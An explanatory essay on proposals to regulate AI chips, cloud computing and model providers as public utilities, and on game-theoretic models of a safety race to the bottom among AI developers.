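# Public utility regulation of AI infrastructure and the race to the bottom in AI development

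## The AI supply chain, public utility regulation and the race to the bottom

Public utility regulation of AI infrastructure is a proposal to place the companies that supply AI's main inputs (computer chips, rented computing power and large models) under special rules like those governments wrote for railways, telephones and electricity. Such rules can require a company to serve every customer, treat customers alike, keep its prices under an official limit or stay out of certain other businesses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) starts from this remark and asks what the comparison would mean in law.

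A separate argument about AI concerns the race to the bottom, in which rivals each lower a standard for fear of falling behind, although all would prefer that none did. People who worry about this think AI developers skimp on safety because each is hurrying to beat the others. The two arguments are in tension because much of utility law exists to curb companies that face too little competition, whereas a race to the bottom is caused by competition. Utility rules might therefore ease the pressure on developers or add to it, depending on how AI markets work and which rules a government picks.

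### The four layers

The AI supply chain has four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) borrowed this division from investors and industry analysts and set it out for lawyers in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Cursor, a tool that writes and edits software on a programmer's instructions, is a good example because its suppliers and its owner appear at so many points in the chain.

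Cursor is an application, the layer of the AI supply chain that customers use directly. A programmer pays for a subscription and types a request, which Cursor passes to a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that other firms can build many products on. The programmer can choose Cursor's own Grok and Composer models, Claude from Anthropic, GPT from OpenAI or Gemini from Google. Cursor reaches Claude, GPT and Gemini through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another company's model and get answers back without holding the model itself. Composer 2.5, however, builds on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

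Models need enormous computing power to train and run, and many developers rent it. The cloud layer of the supply chain consists of warehouses full of computers that customers use over a network. Ali estimates in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly two-thirds of the market. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the developer of Grok, has recently become a large provider too. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Renting computing power to Anthropic and Google now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

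Chips are at the bottom of the supply chain. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is for the use of Nvidia processors, and Anthropic can leave on three months' notice, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Reuters. Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The machines that print the smallest circuits cost up to $200 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Narechania and Sitaraman collected estimates from 2023 that put Nvidia's share of the market for this type of AI processor at between 80 and 95 per cent.

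Several of these companies work in more than one layer. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete. WPLG's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) described the deal as a bid for an edge over Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic, competes with it in models, and owns a coding tool where programmers choose between the two companies' products. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, develops Gemini and rents capacity from SpaceX. It also owns part of Anthropic, as do Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell both Claude and GPT to business customers through their clouds, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*.

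A company that operates in two layers of the supply chain can favour its own products, and a supplier can stop serving a customer that has become a rival. Cursor's cheapest paid plan, at $80 a year, covers only Cursor's own models. Under the terms in Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, a programmer who wants Claude, GPT or Gemini has to take a more expensive plan and then pay list price from the first request. This may not be favouritism, since Cursor presumably has to pay the other developers for every request. Two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI gave notice that it planned to stop supplying Cursor in November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said this was because Musk's companies had broken contracts before and it could not be confident that they would keep to its terms. Cursor still sells access to GPT models, but ordinary contract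 law does not oblige a model developer to keep serving a competitor, as utility law sometimes does.

### What made a business a public utility

The leading American case concerns grain elevators, huge storehouses that lifted grain out of railway cars and poured it into ships. In the 1870s farmers across seven or eight western states sent their grain to Chicago, where nine firms controlled the city's fourteen elevators. Each January the firms agreed on storage prices for the year and published them in the newspapers. Illinois responded with a law in 1871 that capped the charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days, required a licence and forbade discrimination between customers. Munn & Scott, one of the firms, took out no licence and charged more than the cap, and a court fined it $100.

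Munn & Scott argued that a price cap on its grain elevators took its property without due process of law. In *Munn v. Illinois*, decided on 1 March 1877, the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two (Oxford University Press). Chief Justice Waite relied on Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge who had written that the owner of the only wharf in a port may charge no more than a reasonable fee. Waite wrote that property becomes "clothed with a public interest" when its use affects the community at large. The elevators stood in the "gateway of commerce", took a toll from everyone who passed, and together might amount to a "virtual" monopoly. Waite reasoned that an owner who disliked the rules could close the business, and that the rules could apply even though the trade was new and had grown fast. He conceded that legislatures might abuse the power, but thought the remedy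 was to vote them out.

The Court stood by this reasoning when it upheld an 1888 New York law that capped grain elevator charges, according to Justia's summary of the decision. In later decisions, the Court drew on Justice Field's dissent and weakened the precedent, according to an editor's preface to the U.S. Supreme Court opinion.

Three features of the Chicago case recur in the businesses that American law later treated as utilities. The service was an essential input that people bought in order to do something else, competition was weak, and a large public depended on the service and could not easily avoid it. Sitaraman lists railways, shipping, trucking and airlines; electricity and pipelines; the post, the telegraph, the telephone and broadcasting; banking; and, further back, slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses. He says that lawmakers reasoned by analogy to businesses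 already treated as utilities and never applied a mechanical test. Competition could be weak for different reasons. Some markets were natural monopolies, meaning that one firm could supply them at lower total cost than two or more could. In others, a service grew more valuable as more people joined it, or customers found it too expensive to switch.

So nobody can settle whether AI is a utility by looking up a definition. The more useful question is which rules would suit which layer, and the rules differ a good deal. These are the main ones, most of which Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, would carry over to AI:

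- Structural separation is a ban on one company owning businesses in two specified layers of a supply chain.
- A nondiscrimination rule is a duty to offer similarly placed customers, including the provider's own units, the same terms and quality.
- A duty to serve is an obligation to supply every customer who accepts the published terms.
- Rate regulation is official control of what a provider may charge, usually based on its costs plus an allowed return.
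- An interoperability rule makes rival systems work together, as when a telephone company has to let departing customers keep their numbers.
- Entry licensing keeps a firm out of a business until a regulator approves it.
- A public option is a service that government provides alongside private ones, such as parcel post.

All of these apply in advance, whereas antitrust law mostly works through lawsuits over harm already done. Tech Policy Press recounts that nineteenth-century railways secretly gave Standard Oil rebates of up to 50 per cent while farmers and small firms paid full price, the kind of abuse that equal-treatment rules addressed.

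Interoperability and nondiscrimination rules help new companies enter a market, while licensing keeps some out. Legislators have sometimes wanted fewer competitors. Railway companies built costly competing tracks, cut fares until they went bankrupt or merged, and left abandoned lines behind. Sitaraman and Narechania cite this waste as one of the standard reasons for restricting entry.

### A race between two developers

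Suppose that developers A and B are about to release competing models, and each can either test its model fully or cut the testing short. The numbers here are illustrative. If A and B launch at the same time, each earns 10. Shortening the tests allows an earlier launch, and a developer that launches first takes 6 of its rival's earnings, leaving it with 16 and the rival with 4. Shortening them also brings a risk of accidents. An accident with either model would damage trust in both companies, so each developer that shortens its tests reduces A's and B's earnings by 3 apiece.

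| | B tests in full | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests in full** | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 13 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 13, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

If B tests, A earns 10 by testing and 13 by cutting. If B cuts, A earns 1 by testing and 4 by cutting. A does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both cut and each earns 4, when each could have earned 10 if both had tested. When both hurry, neither gets ahead, and only the accident risk remains (10 − 3 − 3 = 4). This can happen even if neither developer is reckless or wrong about the danger. Game theorists call the pattern a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test does not solve the problem, because each developer still gains by breaking it. A common rule, meaning a limit or standard that binds every developer at once, would solve it if somebody enforced it.

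The result holds only if safety work delays a launch and launching sooner wins customers or profit. If full testing took no extra time, or if buyers did not care who launched first, a developer that cut testing would gain no customers and would earn 7 instead of 10. With these numbers, launching first must also be worth more than 3, the part of the accident cost that a developer bears itself when it cuts testing. Someone who doubts that there is a race to the bottom in AI can accept the arithmetic and deny that the industry meets these conditions.

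### Safety and quality

The table includes only the two developers' losses. If each decision to cut testing also exposed the public to an expected loss of 50, the table and the developers' choices would stay the same.

It therefore helps to distinguish safety from quality. Safety means freedom from harm to anyone, including people who have never used the product. Quality means whether the buyer gets correct answers, reliable service and a fair price. If Cursor starts producing code full of errors, programmers notice within days and can move to another tool. But if a model inside Cursor helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the patients are not Cursor's customers, so they cannot respond by cancelling a subscription. In the table's terms, if buyers leave because they notice worse quality, and the hasty developer loses 4 of the 6 it had won by launching early, it would finish with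 9, less than the 10 it could have had by testing.

Product quality and safety partly overlap. A coding tool that wipes its user's files is both a bad product and an unsafe one, and injured outsiders can sometimes sue, which shifts part of their loss to the developer. Buyers also can't punish developers for flaws they can't see. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Still, competition could plausibly raise the quality of AI products while lowering their safety, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

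### Four positions

Supporters of utility regulation, including Sitaraman and Narechania, think that a few companies control inputs everyone else needs, and that rules on access, price and ownership would stop them from abusing that control. Those who fear a race to the bottom see rivalry between developers as the main danger. They want something that slows all developers together, and they have reason to be wary of any rule that adds competitors. Defenders of competition without utility regulation expect new entrants and ordinary law to discipline AI companies better than a regulator would. Advocates of public ownership and provision want government to own or run part of the supply chain, either alongside private suppliers or in place of them.

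They disagree about how concentrated AI markets are, whether the concentration will last, and whether competition has made developers less careful. They also interpret the history of railways, telephones and electricity differently. The most important question for combining the two debates is how utility rules would affect the race. A rule that guarantees every developer cheap computing power might remove the fear of falling behind, or it might let twice as many developers compete to be first.

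## The case for regulating AI as a public utility

Much of the detailed American work on treating AI as a utility comes from one research group, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs. Asad Ramzanali, who runs its AI work, has written a plan for the cloud layer and co-written another for the model layer. Their case is mostly about companies that buy AI inputs from other companies. Thousands of firms build products on models and clouds owned by a handful of suppliers, many of which also sell competing products. The group wants Congress to limit what such suppliers may do to their customers.

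Sitaraman points out that many utility rules protected businesses from one another, rather than consumers from businesses. Others were meant to speed up an industry's development, for instance by getting an integrated electricity system built. He also notes that utilities mostly sell services, which customers can't trade among themselves. If a mill sells flour to one baker for less than to another, the first baker can resell it to the second. But a farmer whom a railway overcharges can't buy the service from a farmer who paid less, because that farmer's grain has already made the journey. Access to a model is somewhere in between, since cloud providers and applications resell it, but on terms the developer sets.

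### The harms they expect

The main worry is that suppliers will favour their own products or their business partners. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) cites an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal agency that enforces American competition law. The FTC found that a large cloud provider had pushed a start-up down the queue for scarce chips to serve a big AI developer that was its partner. This is probably the best single piece of evidence in the case for utility regulation. Such evidence is hard to get because a start-up whose chips arrive late may never learn the reason.

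Other examples show a motive for unfair treatment more than the treatment itself. OpenAI's investment fund has put money into Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers and uses OpenAI's models. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) say this gives OpenAI a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal start-ups and that no law stops it from doing so, but they don't show that it has. Companies have long complained that Amazon copies successful products that run on its cloud. Ramzanali also repeats a report that Amazon would carry HBO Max on its Fire TV devices only if the streaming service's owner, WarnerMedia, extended its cloud contract with Amazon.

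One of his complaints is now partly out of date. In September 2025, each of the three big cloud providers offered built-in access to a leading model only if it had a financial stake in the developer, so GPT-5 was available this way only on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now all resell both Claude and GPT, a change that required no new law.

Besides unfair dealing, Narechania and Sitaraman expect concentration to raise prices, lower quality and hold back new products. They also consider a concentrated market fragile, because the failure of one company or site could disable a good deal of infrastructure. Cloud outages have already grounded flights and halted government services, according to Ramzanali. Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* mentions that the US Postal Service runs hundreds of its operational tasks on cloud services. Narechania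 and Sitaraman also worry that a small number of executives and shareholders will collect most of the wealth from AI. That wealth could give a few companies political influence, in addition to their existing influence over what people read and hear.

An obvious objection is that AI companies do not keep their lead for long. OpenAI received half of business spending on model access at the end of 2023, but Anthropic had overtaken it by 2025. Ramzanali and Rajan call this a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has a monopolist's advantages for some months after a major release. They think it could be worse for application developers than an ordinary monopoly, because small leads compound when technology moves fast. They add that if models became better than people at improving models, one company might stay ahead for good. The claim that small leads compound is hard to reconcile with the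 change of leader it is meant to explain. But a start-up whose product depends on Claude can lose its business within months, even if another company later takes the lead, so their concern about developers still holds.

Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, compares AI to the railways in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a crash unless regulators act first.

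### Why they would not leave it to antitrust

Ramzanali and Rajan object that antitrust suits are slow and expensive. A start-up that a supplier has harmed may have closed by the time it wins. Ramzanali and Rajan also object that the suits would lead to "whack-a-mole" remedies, because each developer would need its own. For example, an order requiring Anthropic to treat its customers equally would not bind OpenAI.

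Ramzanali and Rajan consider two ways to get equal treatment without a new statute. The FTC could write a rule under its existing power over unfair methods of competition, but the rule would be the first of its kind in modern times and would certainly end up in court. AI companies could also promise to treat customers equally, but Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that companies would do so without political pressure, and think that self-regulation often fails to uncover violations. They therefore want Congress to pass a law covering the whole model layer.

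Another common objection is that AI changes too quickly for any statute to keep up. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that AI products change quickly but their supply chain is fairly stable, so legislators can already identify many of the harms. Waiting also gives AI companies time to entrench themselves in the economy and in politics. Events since 2024 only partly support their argument. The supply chain still has the same four layers, but SpaceX has become a large cloud provider and the leading model developer has changed. A law that named particular companies would already need amending, but a law that governed the conduct of any cloud provider or model developer would not.

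### Structural separation

Structural separation aims to reduce the motive for favouritism, since a cloud company that owned no models would have much less reason to favour one developer over another. An equal-treatment rule leaves that motive in place and relies on a regulator to catch violations. Ramzanali puts separation first in his list of six measures for the cloud layer, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google invest in, buy from and compete with the AI companies that rent from them.

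Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle, has gone furthest in turning the idea into legislation. On 1 October 2026 she released the outline of a National AI Charter Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that it would let companies own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. She wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. The precedent is Congress's separation of ordinary banks from investment banks after the crash of 1929. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an interviewer asked her on 1 December whether Amazon would have to give up either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, said it would.

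The plan also bars AI companies from search and social media, and from owning businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. It prohibits companies from sharing board members, owning shares in one another or offering exclusive bundles. Google, which also runs the world's main search engine, would have to split into several companies. SpaceX presumably could not keep both its data centres and Grok. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would probably have to sell their shares in Anthropic.

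How the plan would work is uncertain because it is an outline and not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast notes that it does not define an AI company or explain how the restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. OpenAI, for example, is an investor in Stargate, a venture that builds data centres for OpenAI's exclusive use. If such data centres count as infrastructure, every large developer would have to rent its computers from someone else. If they don't, a company could avoid the ban by refusing to rent to outsiders, which would leave smaller developers with fewer places to rent computers.

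Jayapal's dividing line also leaves one conflict of interest in place. Anthropic sells access to Claude, as well as Claude Code, a tool that writes software and competes with some of the companies that buy that access. If a model and a coding tool both count as AI systems, Anthropic could keep both businesses.

### The Windsurf dispute

Supporters of equal-treatment rules often cite a dispute over Windsurf, a coding tool. The company behind it started in 2021 with software that made computer chips run workloads more efficiently, and switched to an AI coding assistant the next year. By April 2025 its subscription revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. Windsurf's customers could choose between models from several developers, and many used Claude.

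On 5 May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI and Windsurf had reached a deal. Less than a month later, before OpenAI or Windsurf had announced a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off Windsurf's access to Claude models within five days. Some frustrated Windsurf users moved to other coding tools.

Ramzanali and Rajan quote two explanations from Anthropic, both reported by the technology news site TechCrunch. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference that the company wanted to serve customers who would be working with it in the future, and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

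Ramzanali and Rajan suspect that Anthropic also wanted to sell its own coding product, Claude Code. This is an inference, though Anthropic's coding products did become important to its business later that year. Kaplan's explanation is enough for their argument. A supplier withdrew an essential input because of who was about to own the customer, and it relied on press reports about a sale that never happened. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other staff and to license its technology, and Cognition, another AI company, bought the rest of Windsurf.

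The damage was smaller than the case's fame suggests. Windsurf survived, and by January 2026 it offered more than twenty models, with one based on Claude as the default. Ramzanali and Rajan attribute the collapse of the OpenAI deal partly to Windsurf's worries about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and not to the loss of Claude. Kaplan's view also has some merit, since few companies in any industry would willingly supply their closest rival with their best product, especially when it was in short supply.

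Start-ups concluded that the same could happen to them. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, the developer of Grok, from using Claude through Cursor, without having to drop Cursor itself. In May, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) wrote in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that if SpaceX bought Cursor, it would have an incentive to favor its own models within Cursor and to favor Cursor when supplying those models. When the sale went through, the first big cut came instead from an outside supplier, OpenAI, which gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor.

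### A draft neutrality law

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a law to prevent this. It would apply to the model layer, and its main sentence comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which governed the telephone network. A model provider could not make any "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price or service. Service includes access, speed, request limits, reliability and available model versions. The rule would cover customers the provider owns or has invested in, its own investors, and its partners. A provider could still charge more for faster service, provided that comparable customers had the same choice.

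The draft then forbids five specific practices:

- bundling a model with a product that the customer doesn't need in order to use it
- giving affiliated companies priority when computing power is scarce
- charging customers for switching to another model or for using several at once
- using a customer's private business information to compete with it
- making access depend on any of the practices above

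Providers would also have to publish their prices, including discounts, along with their policies on quality of service and on refusing customers.

Ramzanali and Rajan say that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under this law. They are probably right, but Anthropic's lawyers could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI is not "similarly situated" to an independent one. Anthropic's claim that capacity was scarce would have been harder to defend if the freed capacity had gone to Claude Code, because the draft forbids a provider to favour its own businesses in a shortage. The outcome would be much less clear if the capacity had gone to unrelated customers with long contracts. OpenAI left Cursor over a complaint about broken contracts. That case would be a harder test still, because a court might well find it reasonable to drop a customer whose owner has such a record.

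The draft is oddly broad for a proposal that starts from the power of a few gatekeepers. It defines a foundation model as a component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, which would also describe a spam filter. It sets no threshold for size or market share, so a three-person start-up selling access to a small model would have the same duties as Google. Ramzanali and Rajan deliberately chose a sector-wide rule so that officials would not first have to designate the dominant firms. A narrower definition would be easy to write, but someone would then have to decide where to draw the line. The draft also leaves open who would enforce it, listing the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission and a possible new agency as candidates.

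Ramzanali's plan has the same kind of neutrality requirement at the cloud layer. It most directly targets the conduct the FTC found, in which a start-up waited for chips so that a cloud company's partner could have them.

### Switching and interoperability

Equal treatment matters more when customers cannot easily leave. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* uses an imaginary start-up to show why leaving a cloud provider is difficult. The start-up's investor arranges free credits on Amazon's cloud, so its engineers write their software with Amazon's tools and move their data in for free. Later they want a model that Amazon does not offer. To move to Microsoft, they must pay Amazon a fee to take their data out, which can reach thousands of dollars.

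The exit fee is often the smaller part of the cost of switching clouds. Ramzanali also counts retraining staff, rewriting software and replacing other companies' products that worked with the old cloud. Private discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount make prices hard to compare. Some cloud providers have announced an end to exit fees, but Microsoft has other ways to keep customers, such as charging them more for Office when they move data off its cloud.

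An interoperability and portability rule at the cloud layer would address obstacles that companies create, such as exit fees and incompatible interfaces. It could do little about the time it takes to move large datasets or the slowdown when work is split between two distant data centres. Switching is already easier at the model layer, where a programmer using Cursor can pick a different model from a menu. The draft neutrality law would mainly stop providers from charging for the switch.

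### Charters and the duty to serve

Jayapal's plan centres on entry licensing, which Ramzanali's six measures for the cloud do not include. Jayapal would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, modelled on those that national banks need. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would come up for renewal every ten years. Each board would have seats for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. A company that broke the terms of its charter could lose the right to operate.

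This is a strict form of licensing. If makers of coding tools count as AI companies, Windsurf would have needed a vote in Congress at the price OpenAI offered for it. Opponents say licences protect the companies that already have them. Ramzanali's cloud plan would restrict entry only slightly, by limiting foreign adversaries' ownership of American cloud providers and making providers check who their customers are.

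A duty to serve has had less attention. In Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), Matt Huber and Holly Buck suggest that large AI systems could be "forced to provide reasonable rates and access". Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid a developer to cut off a customer because the two compete elsewhere, which amounts to a duty to serve in the cases that worry them most. A full duty would go further than neutrality, because Windsurf would only have to accept Anthropic's published terms and pay, whereas neutrality requires it to show that Anthropic serves someone comparable.

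The duty to serve every customer would fit the cloud and model layers, where customers depend on continuous supply. It would be hard to apply when a developer has too few chips for all its customers, because the developer would have to ration service and a regulator would have to approve the method. Equal cuts would give a hospital no priority over a maker of comedy videos, and a queue would favour whoever came first.

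### Rate regulation

Equal treatment does not guarantee a fair price, because a developer can charge every company the same amount for access to its model and still drive its competitors out. Suppose a developer charges every coding tool, including its own, $30 a month per programmer for access. Supplying that access costs the developer $10, and running a coding tool costs another $5. The developer sells its own tool for $25. On paper the tool loses $10 a month, but the $30 it pays for access stays inside the company, which makes $10 overall. An independent tool has to charge $35 to break even.

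Separating the model business from the tool business would solve this, and so might a limit on the price of access. Utility regulators traditionally set such limits from costs:

**allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × capital base)**

Operating cost is what the company spends to run the service, including electricity and staff. Depreciation is the part of the cost of its equipment that the regulator assigns to the year. The capital base is the money invested in the business that customers have not yet paid back, and the allowed return is the percentage that investors may earn on it.

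A hypothetical model provider has a capital base of $50 billion and an allowed return of 9 per cent, or $4.5 billion a year. With depreciation of $10 billion and operating costs of $12 billion, it may collect $26.5 billion in the year. Models process text in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word, and developers usually charge per million tokens. If the provider handles 10 quadrillion tokens a year, it may charge an average of $2.65 per million.

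The inputs to this calculation are hard to set. Depreciation of $10 billion a year assumes that the equipment lasts about five years. If better chips make it obsolete in half that time, annual depreciation rises to $20 billion and the price to $3.65. If traffic instead doubles and operating costs rise to $18 billion, the price falls to about $1.63, so a rate that was right in January could be far too high by December. The regulator would also have to decide whether customers should pay for failed training runs, and how to divide the total cost between a cheap small model and an expensive large one. Because the return is a percentage of capital, the company would also have an incentive to build more, since another $10 billion of chips would entitle it to a further $900 million a year.

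The Vanderbilt proposals put little weight on price control, though they don't necessarily rank it last among their tools. Narechania and Sitaraman include rate regulation, along with nondiscrimination and open access. But Ramzanali's six measures for the cloud contain no price cap, and the draft neutrality law lets a provider set any price as long as comparable customers pay the same.

Even so, there are good reasons for their emphasis. Most of their examples are about favouritism, and few are about high prices. A price cap also lowers prices only where a company earns more than its costs plus a fair return, and in January 2026 Ramzanali and Rajan described OpenAI and Anthropic as losing billions a year. A regulator applying this formula would have let such a company charge more. Price control makes more sense for the cloud, where Ramzanali reports profit margins well above what regulators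 would expect in a competitive market, although computing has become cheaper.

### Where safety comes in

Most of this case would hold even if every AI model were harmless. Ramzanali and Wheeler base their argument on start-ups, innovation and fair access, and don't discuss safety. Ramzanali's cloud plan covers national security, meaning dependence on a few providers and competition with China. The closest Narechania and Sitaraman come to discussing safety is to suggest that some familiar worries about AI, such as bias and loss of privacy, might result partly from market structure.

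The draft neutrality law handles safety through a list of exceptions. Providers would not have to serve foreign adversaries or companies under sanctions, and Ramzanali and Rajan want them to be able to refuse customers who misuse a model. Under the relevant clause, nothing in the law requires a company to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". This wording needs work because, read literally, it excuses companies from guarding against criminals, when the purpose is evidently to let them do so.

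The draft also lacks a clear exception for cautious releases. Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at breaking into computers and wants to give it to banks and hospitals a month before everyone else so that they can repair their systems. The draft requires that comparable customers get equal access to new versions. The developer could probably defend the early release by arguing that a hospital's security team is not comparable to an ordinary customer, but it would still be taking a legal risk.

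Ramzanali's more recent work puts more emphasis on safety. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the federal government is governing AI with laws written for other purposes. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal talks. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new agency with power over safety testing and transparency as well as competition and data protection. They think rules for a few leading developers may be necessary but will not be enough, because AI depends on cloud, search and data markets that Congress never regulated.

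Huber and Buck, unlike the Vanderbilt group, begin with the dangers of AI. They cite OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Jayapal connects danger and market power most directly. Her office's statement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), describes the billionaires and technology giants that control AI as "locked in a dangerous race to the bottom". In an opinion piece for The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she writes that market structure, surveillance and the profit motive drive the risks of AI. She thinks separating AI companies from the technology giants would allow more responsible models to emerge.

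Her plan would require high-risk systems to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown, and executives would certify their companies' safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. These common rules would have the same effect whether or not Amazon had sold its cloud. The separation would make AI safer only if the companies it let into the market were more careful than the ones already there. Congress could adopt either the testing or the separation without the other.

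## The case that competition lowers safety

Jayapal treats the race to the bottom as a fact about the AI industry. Researchers who worry about such a race have also tried to work out when it would happen. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, measures competitive pressure by how much a developer's chance of winning rises when it puts in a little more effort and its rivals change nothing. If a lottery picks the winner, the pressure is zero, because effort makes no difference. It is also close to zero for a developer that is hopelessly behind or safely ahead. It is greatest when developers are level, since a little more effort could then decide who wins.

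When the slope is steep, a developer gives up a lot by spending staff time and computing power on anything that doesn't help it win. Dafoe's claim is therefore about precautions that buyers don't notice or reward. He also points out that when one developer improves its chance of winning, its rivals' chances fall. Developers therefore put more into winning than they would if they could all agree to do less, even when a careless developer endangers only itself.

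### A simple contest

A small model makes the argument exact. Suppose that *n* identical firms each choose a speed. Firm *i* works at speed *xᵢ*, and the speeds add up to *X*. The firms compete for a prize *V*, the extra profit that goes to whoever arrives first, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed. A catastrophe happens with probability *kX*, so it becomes more likely as the total speed rises, and it costs every firm *L*. Firm *i* expects to earn:

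**V × xᵢ/X − kX × L**

If firm *i* speeds up slightly, its expected prize grows at the rate V(X − xᵢ)/X², and its expected loss grows at the rate kL. It keeps speeding up until the two are equal. Because the firms are identical, each has speed X/n, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(nX) = kL. Rearranging gives the probability of catastrophe, kX:

**risk = (V/L) × (n − 1)/n**

Suppose the prize is worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost each firm $100 billion, so the ratio of prize to loss, V/L, is 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is then 10 per cent with two firms, 13.3 per cent with three and 16 per cent with five, and it stays below 20 per cent however many firms join. The risk rises most when a second firm enters, because a single firm would win the prize at any speed and has no reason to hurry.

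The formula no longer contains the constant *k*, which measures how dangerous a given speed is. If AI development turned out to be twice as dangerous as everyone thought, the firms would halve their speed and the risk would stay the same. A discovery that made development half as dangerous would not lower the risk either, because the firms would go twice as fast.

With three firms, each also expects to lose money, because its expected prize is $6.7 billion and its expected loss from catastrophe is $13.3 billion. Yet no firm gains by leaving. If one left, the other two would settle at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the firm that left would face an expected loss of $10 billion with no chance of the prize.

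The firms go too fast for two reasons. The first is the hazard externality, the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others. When one of the three firms adds a percentage point of risk, it adds $1 billion to its own expected loss and $2 billion to the combined expected loss of its rivals. If a law made each firm pay for the losses it caused its rivals, the risk would fall from 13.3 to 4.4 per cent. The second reason, which accounts for the remaining risk, is the contest for the prize, in which any gain in one firm's chances is a loss to the others. The formula does not include harm to the public.

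The model leaves out much else. Its firms can become safer only by slowing down, whereas real developers can also spend money on safety. The prize is worth the same whenever it arrives, so the firms' best combined speed is close to zero. Some risk would be worth taking if faster development brought new medicines or revenue a year sooner. The model also treats the firms as identical, but a firm with less to lose would go faster. If one of two firms stood to lose only $50 billion, it would have a two-thirds chance of winning the prize, and the risk would rise from 10 to 13.3 per cent.

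### Where the formal argument started

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

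A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so it costs ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives *s* = μ/(en), and:

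**risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)**

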